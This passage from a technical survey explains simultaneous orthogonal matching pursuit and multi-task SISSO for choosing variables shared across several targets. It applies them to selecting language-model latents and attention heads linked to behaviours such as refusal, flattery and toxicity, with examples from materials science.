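where $Y$ has one column per target and row $j$ of $B$ holds the coefficients of variable $j$ for all $K$ targets. Shared sparsity means that only $s$ rows of $B$ contain anything other than zeros. The support is the set of those rows.

### The algorithm

SOMP scales every column of $X$ to length one and then proceeds as follows.

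1. Set the residuals $r_1,\dots,r_K$ equal to the targets, and start with an empty set of variables.
2. Give every variable $j$ the score $\sum_{k=1}^{K} |x_j^\top r_k|$, the sum of its absolute correlations with the residuals.
3. Add the variable with the highest score to the set.
4. Regress each target on all the variables in the set by least squares, and replace the residuals with what these regressions leave unexplained.
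5. Return to step 2, or stop.

Tropp and colleagues suggest stopping after a fixed number of steps, when the total size of the residuals falls below a threshold, or when the highest remaining score does. Least squares leaves the residuals perpendicular to every variable already in the set, so those variables score zero. The algorithm therefore never picks a variable twice, and it also never removes one.

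With a single target, the procedure is ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), and its first pick is the variable that SIS would rank first. With several targets, the sum in step 2 tends to be largest for variables that help to explain all of them. Tropp and colleagues expect this to work best when the same variables explain all the targets well, and say that another rule may be better when they don't. The sum also depends on the units of the targets. A flattery rating from 0 to 100 would outweigh a refusal score of 0 or 1, so the researcher should first put all the scores on the same scale.

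Each step takes about as much computation as running SIS once per target. Choosing 20 latents from 425,984 for five behaviours would take roughly 170 billion multiplications, about a fortieth of what HOLP needs for one behaviour.

A small example shows the effect a second target can have. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be perpendicular columns of length one, and let $x_3 = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$. In a language model, $x_3$ might be a broad latent that responds whenever either of two narrower ones does. The true support is $\{x_1, x_2\}$, and the first target is $y_1 = x_1+x_2$.

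| Targets | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Score of $x_3$ | First pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1 = x_1+x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | $x_3$ |
| $y_1$ and $y_2 = x_1-x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | $x_1$ or $x_2$ |
| $y_1$ and a copy of $y_1$ | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | $x_3$ |

For $y_1$ alone, both true variables contribute to $x_3$'s score, so $x_3$ scores highest. In $y_2$ the two contributions cancel, so $x_3$'s score doesn't change, while the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ each rise by 1. If the algorithm then picks $x_1$, the residuals are $x_2$ and $-x_2$. Now $x_2$ scores 2 and $x_3$ scores 1.41, so the second step picks $x_2$ and completes the support. If the second response were a copy of $y_1$ instead, every score would double and the ranking would be the same as for $y_1$ alone.

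OMP's choice of $x_3$ for $y_1$ is partly defensible, because $y_1$ equals $\sqrt2\,x_3$ exactly and one variable is a simpler explanation than two. That reason no longer applies if $x_3$ is tilted slightly out of the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so that $x_3 = 0.7x_1+0.7x_2+0.14x_0$ with $x_0$ perpendicular to both. Then only $x_1$ and $x_2$ together reproduce $y_1$ exactly. OMP still selects $x_3$ first, because it scores 1.4 against 1 for $x_1$ or $x_2$, and then keeps it. With $y_2$ added, SOMP starts with a correct variable, which scores 2 against 1.4 for $x_3$.

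### The exact recovery condition

For data without noise, there is a simple condition under which the algorithm makes no mistakes. Regress an irrelevant variable $x_j$ on the variables in the support $S$ and call the coefficients $a_{ij}$. The exact recovery condition requires that

$$\max_{j\notin S}\ \sum_{i\in S}|a_{ij}| < 1 .$$

To see why this is enough, suppose that the algorithm has picked only correct variables so far. Each residual is then a combination of variables in the support, so the part of $x_j$ outside their span has no correlation with it, and $x_j^\top r_k = \sum_{i\in S} a_{ij}\,x_i^\top r_k$. Summing over the targets gives

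$$\sum_k |x_j^\top r_k| \;\le\; \sum_{i\in S}|a_{ij}|\sum_k|x_i^\top r_k| \;\le\; \Big(\sum_{i\in S}|a_{ij}|\Big)\max_{i\in S}\sum_k|x_i^\top r_k| .$$

If the sum in brackets is below one, the irrelevant variable scores less than the best variable in the support, so the next pick is also correct. The same argument applies to each later pick until the support is complete.

In the tilted example, the coefficients of $x_3$ are 0.7 and 0.7. Their sum is 1.4, so the condition fails, although SOMP found the right answer from $y_1$ and $y_2$. The condition guarantees success for every choice of coefficients in $B$. When it fails, SOMP gives the wrong answer for only some choices.

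Nobody can check the condition directly without knowing the support. A cruder version needs only the coherence $\mu$, which Tropp and colleagues define as the largest absolute correlation between any two columns. Each support variable has a correlation of at most $\mu$ with $x_j$, so these correlations add up to at most $s\mu$. Converting them into regression coefficients can enlarge the sum by a factor of at most $1/(1-(s-1)\mu)$, which allows for the correlations within the support. The condition therefore holds whenever

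$$\frac{s\mu}{1-(s-1)\mu}<1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad (2s-1)\,\mu < 1 .$$

For a support of 20 latents, this condition requires that no two columns of the table have a correlation above 0.026. Even 425,984 columns of independent normal noise could not meet it with 4,000 prompts, because the largest chance correlation among all pairs would be about 0.11. At that value of $\mu$, the guarantee covers supports of at most five. Real latents include near-copies in neighbouring layers, which bring $\mu$ close to one, so the guarantee covers only a support of one.

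Tropp and colleagues found their theoretical bounds much too pessimistic when they tested SOMP on signals with 128 entries and a collection of 256 columns, half of them single spikes and half complex waves. The collection's coherence is 0.088, so the bound guarantees recovery only for supports of up to six columns. With just two targets and random coefficients, SOMP typically recovered most of a support of 90 columns. Picking columns at random would have recovered about a third of it. However, the columns in that experiment were very evenly spread, which is not true of activations.

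### Why more targets help on average but not in the worst case

The exact recovery condition does not depend on $K$. A guarantee that covers every possible $B$ must cover the case where all the targets are identical. In that case, SOMP makes the same decisions as OMP does on a single copy, as Determe, Louveaux and colleagues (2018) note in *On The Exact Recovery Condition of Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*. They proved that several more recent conditions for OMP also hold for SOMP, but noted that whenever one of those conditions is met, running OMP separately on each target would also find all the supports.

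Ruling out exact copies does not solve the problem, as Davies and Eldar (2010) proved in *Rank Awareness in Joint Sparse Recovery*. They take a target on which OMP picks a wrong variable by some margin, make $K$ copies of it, and change each copy slightly, so that the targets become linearly independent but no score moves by more than the margin. SOMP still picks the wrong variable. In the tilted example, the targets $x_1+x_2$ and $1.1x_1+0.9x_2$ are linearly independent, yet $x_3$ scores 2.8 against 2.1 for $x_1$ and 1.9 for $x_2$.

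Gribonval, Rauhut and colleagues (2008), in *Atoms of all channels, unite!*, likewise found that their worst-case results for SOMP were much like those for a single target and put severe restrictions on the columns. They got much more favourable results when they analysed the algorithm's average performance with random coefficients.

Suppose that 20 support variables are uncorrelated with each other, and that an irrelevant variable has a correlation of 0.1 with each. The sum in the exact recovery condition is $20\times0.1 = 2$, so the condition fails. If all 20 coefficients equal 1, the algorithm selects the irrelevant variable first, because it scores 2 and each support variable scores 1.

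Suppose instead that each coefficient is 1 or −1 at random. The contributions to the irrelevant variable's score then mostly cancel, and it scores higher than the true variables only if at least 16 of the 20 signs agree, which happens 1.2% of the time. That is still too often when a table has thousands of irrelevant columns. With ten targets whose signs are independent, each true variable has a total score of 10. The irrelevant variable can exceed that only if almost all the signs agree in target after target, which has a probability below one in ten million.

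So the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of targets. Eldar and Rauhut (2009), in *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation*, proved such a result for a penalised regression that selects variables for all targets jointly. Their rate is faster than in earlier results for greedy methods, whose bounds are useful only when there are many targets. Yet SOMP often performed best in simulations, which suggests that the difference in rates comes more from the proofs than from the algorithms. Average-case results also cover larger supports, of order $n$ for $n$ rows, compared with order $\sqrt n$ for worst-case results.

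Pooling scores across targets also helps a method that never refits. In *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Thresholding*, Gribonval, Mailhe and colleagues analysed a procedure that computes a pooled score for every column once and keeps the columns with the highest scores. This is SIS with several targets, and here too the average-case conditions on the columns were much weaker than the worst-case ones.

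All of this depends on coefficients that vary independently from one target to the next, and behaviour scores may be far from that. For example, the scores for refusing and for giving evasive answers could be nearly the same column, in which case adding the second would be like adding a copy of $y_1$.

Near-copies still help against noise. If five raters score the same behaviour and make independent errors, the errors partly average out. *Performance of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Multiple Measurement Vectors* (Ding, Chen and Gu, 2011) studies a version of the algorithm that adds squared scores instead of absolute ones, and shows that it still finds the support when the noise is small compared with all the targets combined. One very noisy target therefore doesn't stop the algorithm from finding the support if the others are clean enough, whereas OMP on the noisy target alone might fail.

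### The rank of the targets

The rank of $Y$, which is the number of linearly independent targets, measures how much the targets differ from one another. Davies and Eldar proved that without noise the targets determine the support uniquely if and only if

$$s < \frac{\mathrm{spark}(X) - 1 + \mathrm{rank}(Y)}{2},$$

where the spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. At its largest, the spark is one more than the number of rows. In that case a support of 20 needs 40 rows with one target, 36 with five independent targets and only 21 with twenty. If two columns are identical, the spark is 2 and the inequality cannot hold for any support. More behaviours would not help to choose between two duplicate latents.

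When there are as many independent targets as support variables, a simple method finds the support exactly. The targets then span the same space as the support variables, so the method only has to check which columns lie in that space. Radar and antenna engineers call this MUSIC, and Feng and Bresler applied it to this kind of problem well before sparse recovery became popular. In the tilted example, the targets $x_1+x_2$ and $1.1x_1+0.9x_2$ are nearly identical but still span the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$. SOMP picks $x_3$ first, but MUSIC rejects it because it lies outside that plane.

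SOMP misses this because nearly identical targets add up in its scores. If nine of ten targets are almost the same, the direction they share counts nine times. Davies and Eldar suggest replacing the residuals with an orthonormal basis for the space they span, so that each independent direction counts once. Their best algorithm also removes the selected variables' contribution from the remaining columns and rescales those columns to length one. Without that last step, each correct pick lowers the rank of the residuals by one but generally leaves them dependent on all $s$ variables, and the advantage fades as the algorithm proceeds.

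The comparison used random tables of 32 rows and 256 columns, with random coefficients and no noise. For a support of 16 columns, no method had much success with one target. SOMP's success rate rose with more targets but levelled off at about 80% of runs, and targets beyond 16 didn't help. The best algorithm reached 100% with 16 targets, and with that many it could recover supports of up to 23 columns.

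Applying this to behaviour scores is harder because noise gives any set of targets full rank, so the researcher has to decide which directions in $Y$ are signal. In the example with near-copies, only the small difference between two almost equal targets distinguishes $x_1$ and $x_2$ from $x_3$. An orthonormal basis magnifies that difference along with any noise in it. Davies and Eldar left noise out of their analysis, and at the time nobody had worked out how much noise the MUSIC approach tolerates in this setting.

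### When sharing hurts

Sometimes the targets have little in common. Tropp and colleagues tested this case by giving each of $K$ signals its own random set of $T$ columns and stopping SOMP after $T$ steps. Every column SOMP chose belonged to at least one signal, but $T$ choices could not cover the roughly $KT$ columns in use.

When the data are noisy, pooling also makes it harder to find variables that affect only one target. With 4,000 prompts, 425,984 independent normal latents and ten uncorrelated behaviour scores, the highest total score that an irrelevant latent reaches by chance is about 0.29. A latent that affects all ten behaviours can beat this with a correlation of about 0.03 with each, whereas it would need 0.075 if the researcher screened one behaviour alone. A latent that affects only one behaviour needs a correlation of about 0.18 with it when the behaviours are pooled.

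More precise results exist for versions of the lasso that treat each row of $B$ as a block. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, studied a penalty that adds up only the largest absolute coefficient in each row,

$$\sum_j \max_k |b_{jk}| .$$

Once a variable has a coefficient of 2 for one target, it can have any coefficient between −2 and 2 for the others without increasing the penalty. This favours solutions in which the targets share variables.

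They considered two targets, each with a support of size $s$, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of each support that the two share. The columns are independent and normal. Up to small corrections, the joint method needs $(4-3\alpha)\,s\log p$ rows to recover both supports, and two separate lassos need $2s\log p$. Each method almost always fails with fewer rows than its threshold and almost always succeeds with more. The joint method needs fewer rows than separate lassos only if $\alpha$ exceeds 2/3. For $s=20$ and 425,984 columns, separate lassos need about 520 rows. The joint method needs about 260 if the supports are identical, 650 if half of each support is shared and 1,040 if nothing is.

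These figures also assume that every shared variable has almost the same absolute coefficient for both targets, as with a latent that raises refusal as much as it lowers flattery. If the absolute coefficients clearly differ, the requirement rises to $(4-2\alpha)\,s\log p$, which equals that of separate lassos at full overlap and is higher at any lower overlap. It is hard to imagine knowing in advance that a set of behaviours has more than two-thirds overlap and effects of nearly equal size.

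Obozinski, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Support union recovery in high-dimensional multivariate regression*, analysed a gentler penalty, the sum over rows of $\sqrt{\sum_k b_{jk}^2}$. Their aim was to find the union of the supports, that is, every variable that matters for at least one target. Least squares on that union, followed by dropping the small coefficients, can then sort out which variable belongs to which target. For independent normal columns, the method needs about $2\psi\log(p-s)$ rows, where $s$ is now the size of the union and

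$$\psi = \text{the largest eigenvalue of } Z^\top Z, \qquad Z = \text{the non-zero rows of } B, \text{ each scaled to length one}.$$

The number $\psi$ lies between $s/K$ and $s$. The targets $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the first example have the coefficient rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which give $\psi = s/K = 1$, the best possible value. For $y_1$ and its copy, both rows are $(1, 1)$ and $\psi = 2$, so the second target brings no gain. SOMP behaved the same way on these targets. Targets with disjoint supports also bring no gain, but they do no harm. Obozinski and colleagues proved that their method never needs more rows of data than separate lassos when the support variables are uncorrelated.

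Correlation can reverse this. When columns are correlated, the formula for $\psi$ contains the inverse of the support variables' covariance matrix. If two targets each depend on a different variable and the two variables have a correlation of ±0.5, Obozinski and colleagues' formula gives $\psi = 1.5$ for the joint method and 1 for separate lassos, so the joint method needs 50% more rows. Their theorems also assume a slightly stronger form of the exact recovery condition, with population correlations in place of sample ones, and latents that duplicate each other violate it.

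These thresholds are for a different algorithm from SOMP, but they suggest a sensible precaution: screening each behaviour separately as well as jointly, to see whether the joint list leaves out anything the separate lists include. Experiments are needed to find out whether behaviours such as flattery and lying share any components.

### Token directions in attention heads

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) used SOMP to find attention heads that specialise in a topic. The unembedding matrix, the last matrix in a transformer, contains one direction for each possible next token. If a head's output points along the direction for "July", it pushes the model towards writing "July". The researchers looked for the few token directions that best account for a head's outputs across a set of prompts.

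The algorithm is the same as before, but the quantities play different roles.

| | Selecting latents for behaviours | Head Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | Prompts | Entries of the residual stream |
| Columns to choose from | Latents | Token directions |
| Targets | Behaviour scores | The head's output on each prompt |
| What the targets share | A set of latents | A set of tokens |

Head Pursuit assumes that sparsity is shared across many prompts for one head. It does not search for components common to several behaviours, and its calculation uses no behaviour scores.

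Basile and colleagues ran the open language model Mistral-7B on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and averaged each head's output over the tokens of the prompt. The first five tokens that SOMP picked for one head in layer 25 were December, July, April, October and February. For a head in layer 24, they were British, American, European, German and English.

They compared this with the logit lens, an older technique that multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This amounts to a single step of matching pursuit on one example. To apply it to many prompts, they counted which tokens came up most often. For the layer 25 head, these were Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October and February. The layer 24 list included American, Americans and America. SOMP avoids such repeats because once it picks "American", the regression removes that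 direction from the residuals, and near-duplicates correlate only weakly with what remains.

To find the heads for a topic, the researchers restricted the unembedding matrix to relevant words, such as the names of countries. They ran SOMP on each head with these words, typically for 50 steps, and ranked the heads by how much of the variance in each head's output the chosen words explained. Although SOMP produces the scores, selecting heads this way works like screening because each head is scored separately, so two heads that do the same job would both rank high.

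Token directions outnumber the dimensions of the stream, and many are close to each other, so the coherence bound gives no useful recovery guarantee. This largely doesn't affect the ranking, which uses only the fraction of variance explained. That fraction hardly depends on whether SOMP picks "American" or "Americans". If the word list has not many more than 50 entries, 50 steps select most of it, and the score is close to that of a plain regression on the whole list.

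### What happened when the researchers flipped the heads

Basile and colleagues tested their rankings by multiplying the output of the top-ranked heads by −1 while the model ran. As a control, they did the same to ten random sets of heads, with the same number of heads in each layer and none from the selected set. They also did this to the heads that the logit lens had ranked highest for the same words.

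In the first experiment, they ranked the heads on TriviaQA's training questions and measured the effect of flipping them on separate test questions, just over 6% of which have a country as the answer. Flipping eight heads, 0.8% of the total, was enough to make answers to the country questions noticeably worse. Answers to the other questions got worse more slowly as more heads were flipped, which was to be expected because a question whose answer is a city or a person may also require knowledge about countries. Flipping random heads made no significant difference. Flipping the logit-lens heads worsened answers to both kinds of question equally, so those heads mattered for answering questions but had no special connection with countries.

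The second experiment concerned toxic text. Another language model extracted toxic words from Mistral's responses, and the researchers used these words to select heads. They then gave Mistral prompts from two collections designed to provoke toxic text, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), and counted the responses that a separate classifier judged toxic. The numbers below are fractions of the count without intervention. For random heads, they are medians over ten sets, with the interquartile range in brackets.

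| Prompts | Heads flipped | SOMP | Logit lens | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 (0.94–1.13) |
| RTP | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 (0.89–1.05) |
| RTP | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 (1.00–1.22) |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 (0.92–0.98) |
| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 (0.90–1.00) |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 (0.91–0.98) |

With 16 or 32 heads, the selected heads clearly differ from random ones. Their advantage over the logit lens is less certain. It is large for 32 heads on TET, 0.49 against 0.68, but only 0.05 on RTP. For eight heads on TET, the logit lens did slightly better. Each of these numbers comes from a single set of heads, and the random sets show that results can easily vary by 0.1 or more between sets.

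The researchers also counted toxic words that they had held out when selecting the heads. Flipping 32 heads reduced these to 0.72 of the original count on RTP and 0.56 on TET, so the effect extends beyond the words used for selection. Flipping eight heads did not change their count on RTP. Both measures count toxicity without checking whether the text still made sense, so they would also treat gibberish as non-toxic.

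An experiment with image captions did measure quality. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image-accepting model built on Mistral, described photographs while the researchers flipped 16 heads they had selected for colour words. Colour words fell to 18% of their original frequency, while a standard measure of agreement with human captions stayed at 91% of its original value. Flipping 16 heads chosen with the logit lens reduced colour words only to 76%, and flipping random heads made them slightly more common. Multiplying the output of the 32 top-ranked colour heads by 5 instead of −1 made colour words 2.4 times as frequent. This is better evidence for a specific effect than the toxicity results, because the captions lost most of their colour words but still agreed with human captions almost as well as before.

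In a traffic sign naming task, flipping 32 random heads cut the accuracy of two other models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to about 40% of its normal level. Flipping the selected heads cut it to zero, but the comparison means less because the random control also did so much damage. These models have fewer heads, so 32 is a larger share of the total.

Basile and colleagues selected heads by what they represent, then showed that many of them also cause the behaviour. Their experiments provide much less evidence about heads the ranking missed. A head could help with country questions by passing information to later layers in a form that does not resemble any country's name. It would rank low because country tokens would explain little of its output. The random sets of heads would reveal such heads only if they were common.

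The paper notes that SOMP assumes linear structure and that an incomplete or noisy word list can lead to the wrong heads. The word list caused this problem with Gemma3-12B, where some sentiment words consist of several tokens. SOMP selected heads that specialise in producing single letters, so the researchers had to restrict the list to single-token words.

Basile and colleagues also selected 16 heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B for each of six image classification tasks and compared the lists. Two tasks that involve reading digits had many heads in common, and so did two that involve satellite and aerial images. Flipping the heads selected for one task also hurt the related task more than unrelated ones. Flipping the heads selected for digits even reduced accuracy on traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. Each list was made separately, so the overlap is evidence about the model and cannot be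 a product of joint selection.

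## Screening for several targets at once in materials science

SOMP picks one variable at a time and never removes one. Materials scientists use SISSO (sure independence screening and sparsifying operator), which can pool several targets in much the same way but can revise its choices, because it first screens for a shortlist and then searches the shortlist exhaustively. Ouyang, Curtarolo and colleagues (2018) introduced it for a single target in *SISSO*. Ouyang, Ahmetcik and colleagues (2019) extended it to several targets with shared sparsity in *Simultaneous learning of several materials properties from incomplete databases with multi-task SISSO*.

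### From a few physical quantities to billions of formulas

The 2018 paper's main test used 82 octet binaries, which are compounds of two elements with eight valence electrons between them, such as table salt. The target was the calculated energy difference between the rock salt and zinc blende crystal structures. The inputs were 23 basic quantities for each compound.

SISSO allows the energy to depend nonlinearly on these quantities. It makes new columns by combining the quantities with operations such as addition, division, square roots and exponentials, then combines the results again. A column might hold an ionisation energy divided by the square of an atomic radius. The program leaves out physically meaningless combinations, such as a length plus an energy. One round of combining gave 556 columns, two gave about 100,000 and three gave about 100 billion. The final model is a weighted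 sum of a few columns, so all the nonlinearity is inside them.

The selection then works as follows.

1. Screen all columns against the target and keep those with the highest absolute correlations. The top column is the best one-term model.
2. Fit that model and compute the residual.
3. Screen all columns against the residual and add the best ones to the shortlist.
4. Fit every possible pair from the shortlist by least squares and keep the best pair.
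5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the residual of the best pair, then search all triples, and so on.

If each screen adds only one column, there is nothing to search and the method becomes OMP. Longer shortlists let it correct early mistakes. In the earlier example where OMP was stuck with the tilted column $x_3$, a first screen of three columns would keep $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the search over pairs would then find the right two.

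The number of possible subsets limits how many columns can be searched. For the octet binaries, Ouyang and colleagues could use a shortlist of 500,000 columns when searching for pairs, but only 6,000 for triples and 200 for sets of five. The larger searches required up to about 100 billion regressions. Faster hardware reduces the running time by a constant factor. *A high-performance and portable implementation of the SISSO method* (Eibl, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports cutting the total running time from 1.5 hours on 72 processor cores to under four minutes on 128 graphics processors, for a problem with 20.8 billion candidate models in the last search.

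SISSO predicted held-out octet binaries better than OMP did, with the lowest error at two terms. The selection was also fairly stable. When Ouyang and colleagues left out one compound at a time and repeated the whole procedure, they got the same single formula in 79 of 82 runs, the same pair in 73 and the same triple in 58. That is impressive with 100 billion candidates and 82 compounds, but leaving out one compound is a mild test. *Machine-learning octet AB-type binary compounds across chemical space with domain knowledge* (2026) ran SISSO separately for each model in an ensemble trained on this class of compounds and obtained many different formulas. Ouyang and colleagues also say that the equations need not be unique, since functions of some inputs can closely approximate others. Good predictions from SISSO are therefore weak evidence that it has found the right variables.

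The screen can also miss a column that is useful only alongside another. Purcell, Scheffler and Ghiringhelli (2023), in *Recent advances in the SISSO method and their implementation*, constructed a target from two formulas and added a decoy column, a noisy copy of the target, that fitted better than either formula alone. The residual after fitting the decoy gave little indication of what was missing, and SISSO needed a shortlist of over 400 columns to recover the true pair. To fix this, they keep the residuals of several one-term models, such as the best 25 or 50, and score each column by its highest squared correlation with any of those residuals. With 50 residuals, SISSO found the true pair immediately. This works only if one of the two columns correlates well enough with the target to appear among those models. In *Can we predict interface dipoles based on molecular properties?* (2021),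 neither term of a useful formula correlated well enough, and the first screen dropped both.

### One set of formulas for several properties

The multi-task version has $K$ targets. Target $k$ has known values $y_k$ for $N_k$ materials, and $X_k$ holds the candidate columns for those materials. The method looks for coefficients $b_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N_k}\,\|y_k - X_k b_k\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|B\|_0 ,$$

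where $B$ has the $b_k$ as its columns and $\|B\|_0$ counts the rows of $B$ with at least one non-zero entry. Adding a formula costs the same whether one target uses it or all of them do.

To screen, the method standardises the candidate columns and gives column $j$ the score

$$\theta_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle x_{jk},\, y_k\rangle^2}\,,$$

where $x_{jk}$ is column $j$ restricted to the materials with a known value for target $k$. If the targets are also standardised and have equally many values, $\theta_j$ is proportional to the root mean square of the column's correlations with the targets. After the first round, the $K$ residuals take the place of the targets. The search fits each subset separately to every target and keeps the subset with the lowest average squared error. With one new column per screen, this would be SOMP with squared scores in place of absolute ones.

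Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to octet binaries in more than two crystal structures, treating each energy difference as one target. They report that the models stayed accurate when 50% or more of the values were missing at random. A compound with only one known energy difference still contributes to the choice of formulas, because that value is included in the sum for its target.

Their other application was to classify compounds as metals or nonmetals. SISSO searches for two formulas to use as the axes of a map that separates the two classes, and the screen favours formulas for which the classes overlap least. The single-target version had done this for 299 compounds of 15 crystal types with three errors, but it had needed new inputs as the data became more varied. One set of inputs separated 132 rock-salt compounds perfectly, but left seven compounds in the overlap when the researchers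 extended the data to 217 compounds of five types. SISSO also needs enough data. In *Boosting SISSO Performance on Small Sample Datasets by Using Random Forests Prescreening* (2024), its accuracy on the 299-compound problem fell below 90% with 45 training examples.

The multi-task version draws one map per crystal type. All maps have the same two formulas as axes, but the boundary between metals and nonmetals can differ between maps. Ouyang and colleagues report that only this version accurately described a larger collection with more crystal types. Some of the improvement may come from drawing many boundaries instead of one, not from choosing better formulas.

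### How the pooling rule decides what survives

SOMP adds up a feature's absolute correlations with the targets, while multi-task SISSO takes their root mean square, so the two can rank features differently. Suppose feature A has a correlation of 0.5 with each of three targets, and feature B has a correlation of 0.9 with one target and zero with the others. SOMP ranks A higher (1.5 against 0.9), but multi-task SISSO ranks B higher (about 0.52 against 0.50).

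| Rule | Feature A | Feature B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 1.5 | 0.9 | A |
| Root mean square | 0.50 | 0.52 | B |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.9 | B |

The root mean square can be justified in terms of prediction. Regressing a standardised target on one feature reduces its unexplained variance from 1 to $1-r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation. The average over the targets is $1-\theta^2$, which is 75% for feature A and 73% for feature B. B is therefore the better choice for minimising average error with only one feature, but A is still the better choice for finding a mechanism common to all three targets.

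A feature correlated with only one of $K$ targets ranks above a feature that has correlation $g$ with all of them if its correlation exceeds $gK$ under the sum, $g\sqrt K$ under the root mean square, or $g$ under the maximum. The root mean square therefore favours single-target features less as targets are added. With five targets, a feature with a correlation of 0.6 with one target and zero with the rest has a root mean square of 0.27, so it ranks below a feature with a correlation of 0.3 with all five.

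Noise also affects the ranking. The table gives the approximate correlation a real latent needs to outrank all of the noise in the earlier example, which has 4,000 prompts, ten uncorrelated behaviour scores and 425,984 latents that are independent normal noise.

| Rule | Latent affects one behaviour | Latent affects all ten equally |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Root mean square | 0.095 | 0.03 |
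| Maximum | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| One behaviour screened alone | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Here the root mean square is about as sensitive as the sum to shared latents, and much more sensitive to specialised ones. Squaring makes one large correlation count for more than many small ones, and the noise consists mostly of small ones. So the root mean square is a sensible default when nobody knows how much the behaviours share.

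### Missing labels

The score $\theta_j$ can underweight targets that have fewer values than others. The 2019 paper standardises the columns but does not mention standardising the targets, and its scalar product sums over materials. Taken literally, this means that target $k$ contributes $N_k\sigma_k r_{jk}$, where $\sigma_k$ is the target's standard deviation and $r_{jk}$ the correlation. Suppose a researcher has 4,000 refusal labels and 400 flattery labels with the same standard deviation. A latent with a correlation of 0.1 with refusal contributes $4{,}000\times0.1=400$ units, while one with a correlation of 0.5 with flattery contributes only $400\times0.5=200$. The fitting step divides by $N_k$, which gives both behaviours equal weight, so the screen could discard latents that are needed to fit flattery.

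Using plain correlations instead gives too much weight to behaviours with few labels, because their correlations are noisier. Among 425,984 noise latents, the largest chance correlation is about 0.075 with 4,000 labels but 0.23 with 400. If two behaviours have 4,000 labels and a third has 400, a latent with a true correlation of 0.1 with all three would rank below about 200 noise latents that happen to fit the 400 labels. Multiplying each correlation by $\sqrt{N_k}$ before pooling puts the noise on the same scale for every behaviour. The real latent then scores about 5.3, and the best noise latent about 3.1.

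The method also handles gaps well by leaving them empty and, for each target, centring each column over only the rows that have a value for that target. Suppose a researcher can score flattery only on prompts in which the user states an opinion. Entering 0 for all other prompts would make a latent for stated opinions correlate with flattery, even if it were equally active whether or not the model flattered the user. Leaving the gaps empty avoids this. But such labels are not missing at random, so the favourable results with half of the values removed do not show how well the selected latents would work on other kinds of prompt.

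### Results with catalysts

Andersen, Levchenko and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence that choosing variables jointly helps in *Beyond scaling relations for the description of catalytic materials*. They predicted how strongly six atoms and molecules, including carbon, oxygen and carbon monoxide, bind to metal surfaces. They treated each of the six as a separate task and weighted all tasks equally in the error, regardless of how many data points each had. Choosing one set of formulas for all six gave better predictions than choosing a separate set for each. The coefficients differed between tasks in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of shared selection.

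The researchers trained their model on pure metals, used half of their alloy data to choose its complexity and tested it on the other half. The typical error was 0.15 eV, compared with 0.28 eV for the standard method, which infers one binding energy from another. On two types of surface unlike those in the training data, the error rose to about 0.30 eV. When the researchers also used some of the data from these surfaces to choose the model, much simpler formulas performed best. These reduced the errors on the remaining data for the two surfaces to 0.21 and 0.24 eV, but slightly increased the error for alloys, from 0.15 to 0.18 eV. A language-model researcher could likewise include several kinds of prompt when deciding how many latents to keep.

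Foppa, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2021) studied only nine catalysts in *Materials genes of heterogeneous catalysis from clean experiments and artificial intelligence*. They measured the share of reacted propane that became acrylic acid and treated each of nine temperatures as a task, which gave 76 data points. Multi-task SISSO chose two formulas from billions of candidates. The error was 1.46 percentage points on the training data and 6.76 when predicting a catalyst left out of training. Much of the second error came from one unusually selective catalyst.

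Foppa and colleagues say that using several temperatures increases the effective number of data points. This is true for measurement noise, but the chosen formulas do not contain the temperature, so each has only nine distinct values, one per catalyst. By chance, about 300 of a billion unrelated, normally distributed columns would correlate above 0.99 with any given list of nine numbers. Extra targets can't fully make up for a lack of independent rows, and this also applies to a researcher who scores 50 prompts for twenty behaviours.

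The coefficients of both formulas changed sign at about 350 °C. The model allows this because it shares only the choice of formulas. Squaring the correlations also removes their signs, so a latent that increases flattery and reduces refusal would get credit for both. Foppa and colleagues attach less meaning to the individual quantities in the formulas than to the overall picture, because other, correlated quantities could capture the same processes.

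Tasks can also represent different sources of data for the same property. *Distilling universal activity descriptors for perovskite catalysts from multiple data sources* used multi-task learning because published measurements from different experiments were not directly comparable. For behaviour scores, each rater could be a task, so that a strict rater and a lenient one could have different intercepts and slopes. Ouyang and colleagues proposed a similar use for properties calculated at several levels of accuracy. A researcher could use this approach to combine automatic ratings of all 4,000 prompts with human ratings of a few hundred.

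### Translating the procedure to a language model

The following steps adapt the method to language models, with the changes to the score suggested above. Prompts replace materials, activations replace the values of formulas, and behaviour scores replace properties. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this adapted procedure.

1. Record one activation per latent and prompt, and score each behaviour on the prompts where it can occur. Leave the other scores blank.
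2. For each behaviour, compute every latent's correlation with the score over the labelled prompts and multiply it by $\sqrt{N_k}$.
3. Rank the latents by the root mean square of these values and keep the best. Add the top latents for each behaviour separately, in case the pooled ranking missed a specialist.
4. Fit each behaviour on the best shared latent, screen again using the residuals, and extend the shortlist.
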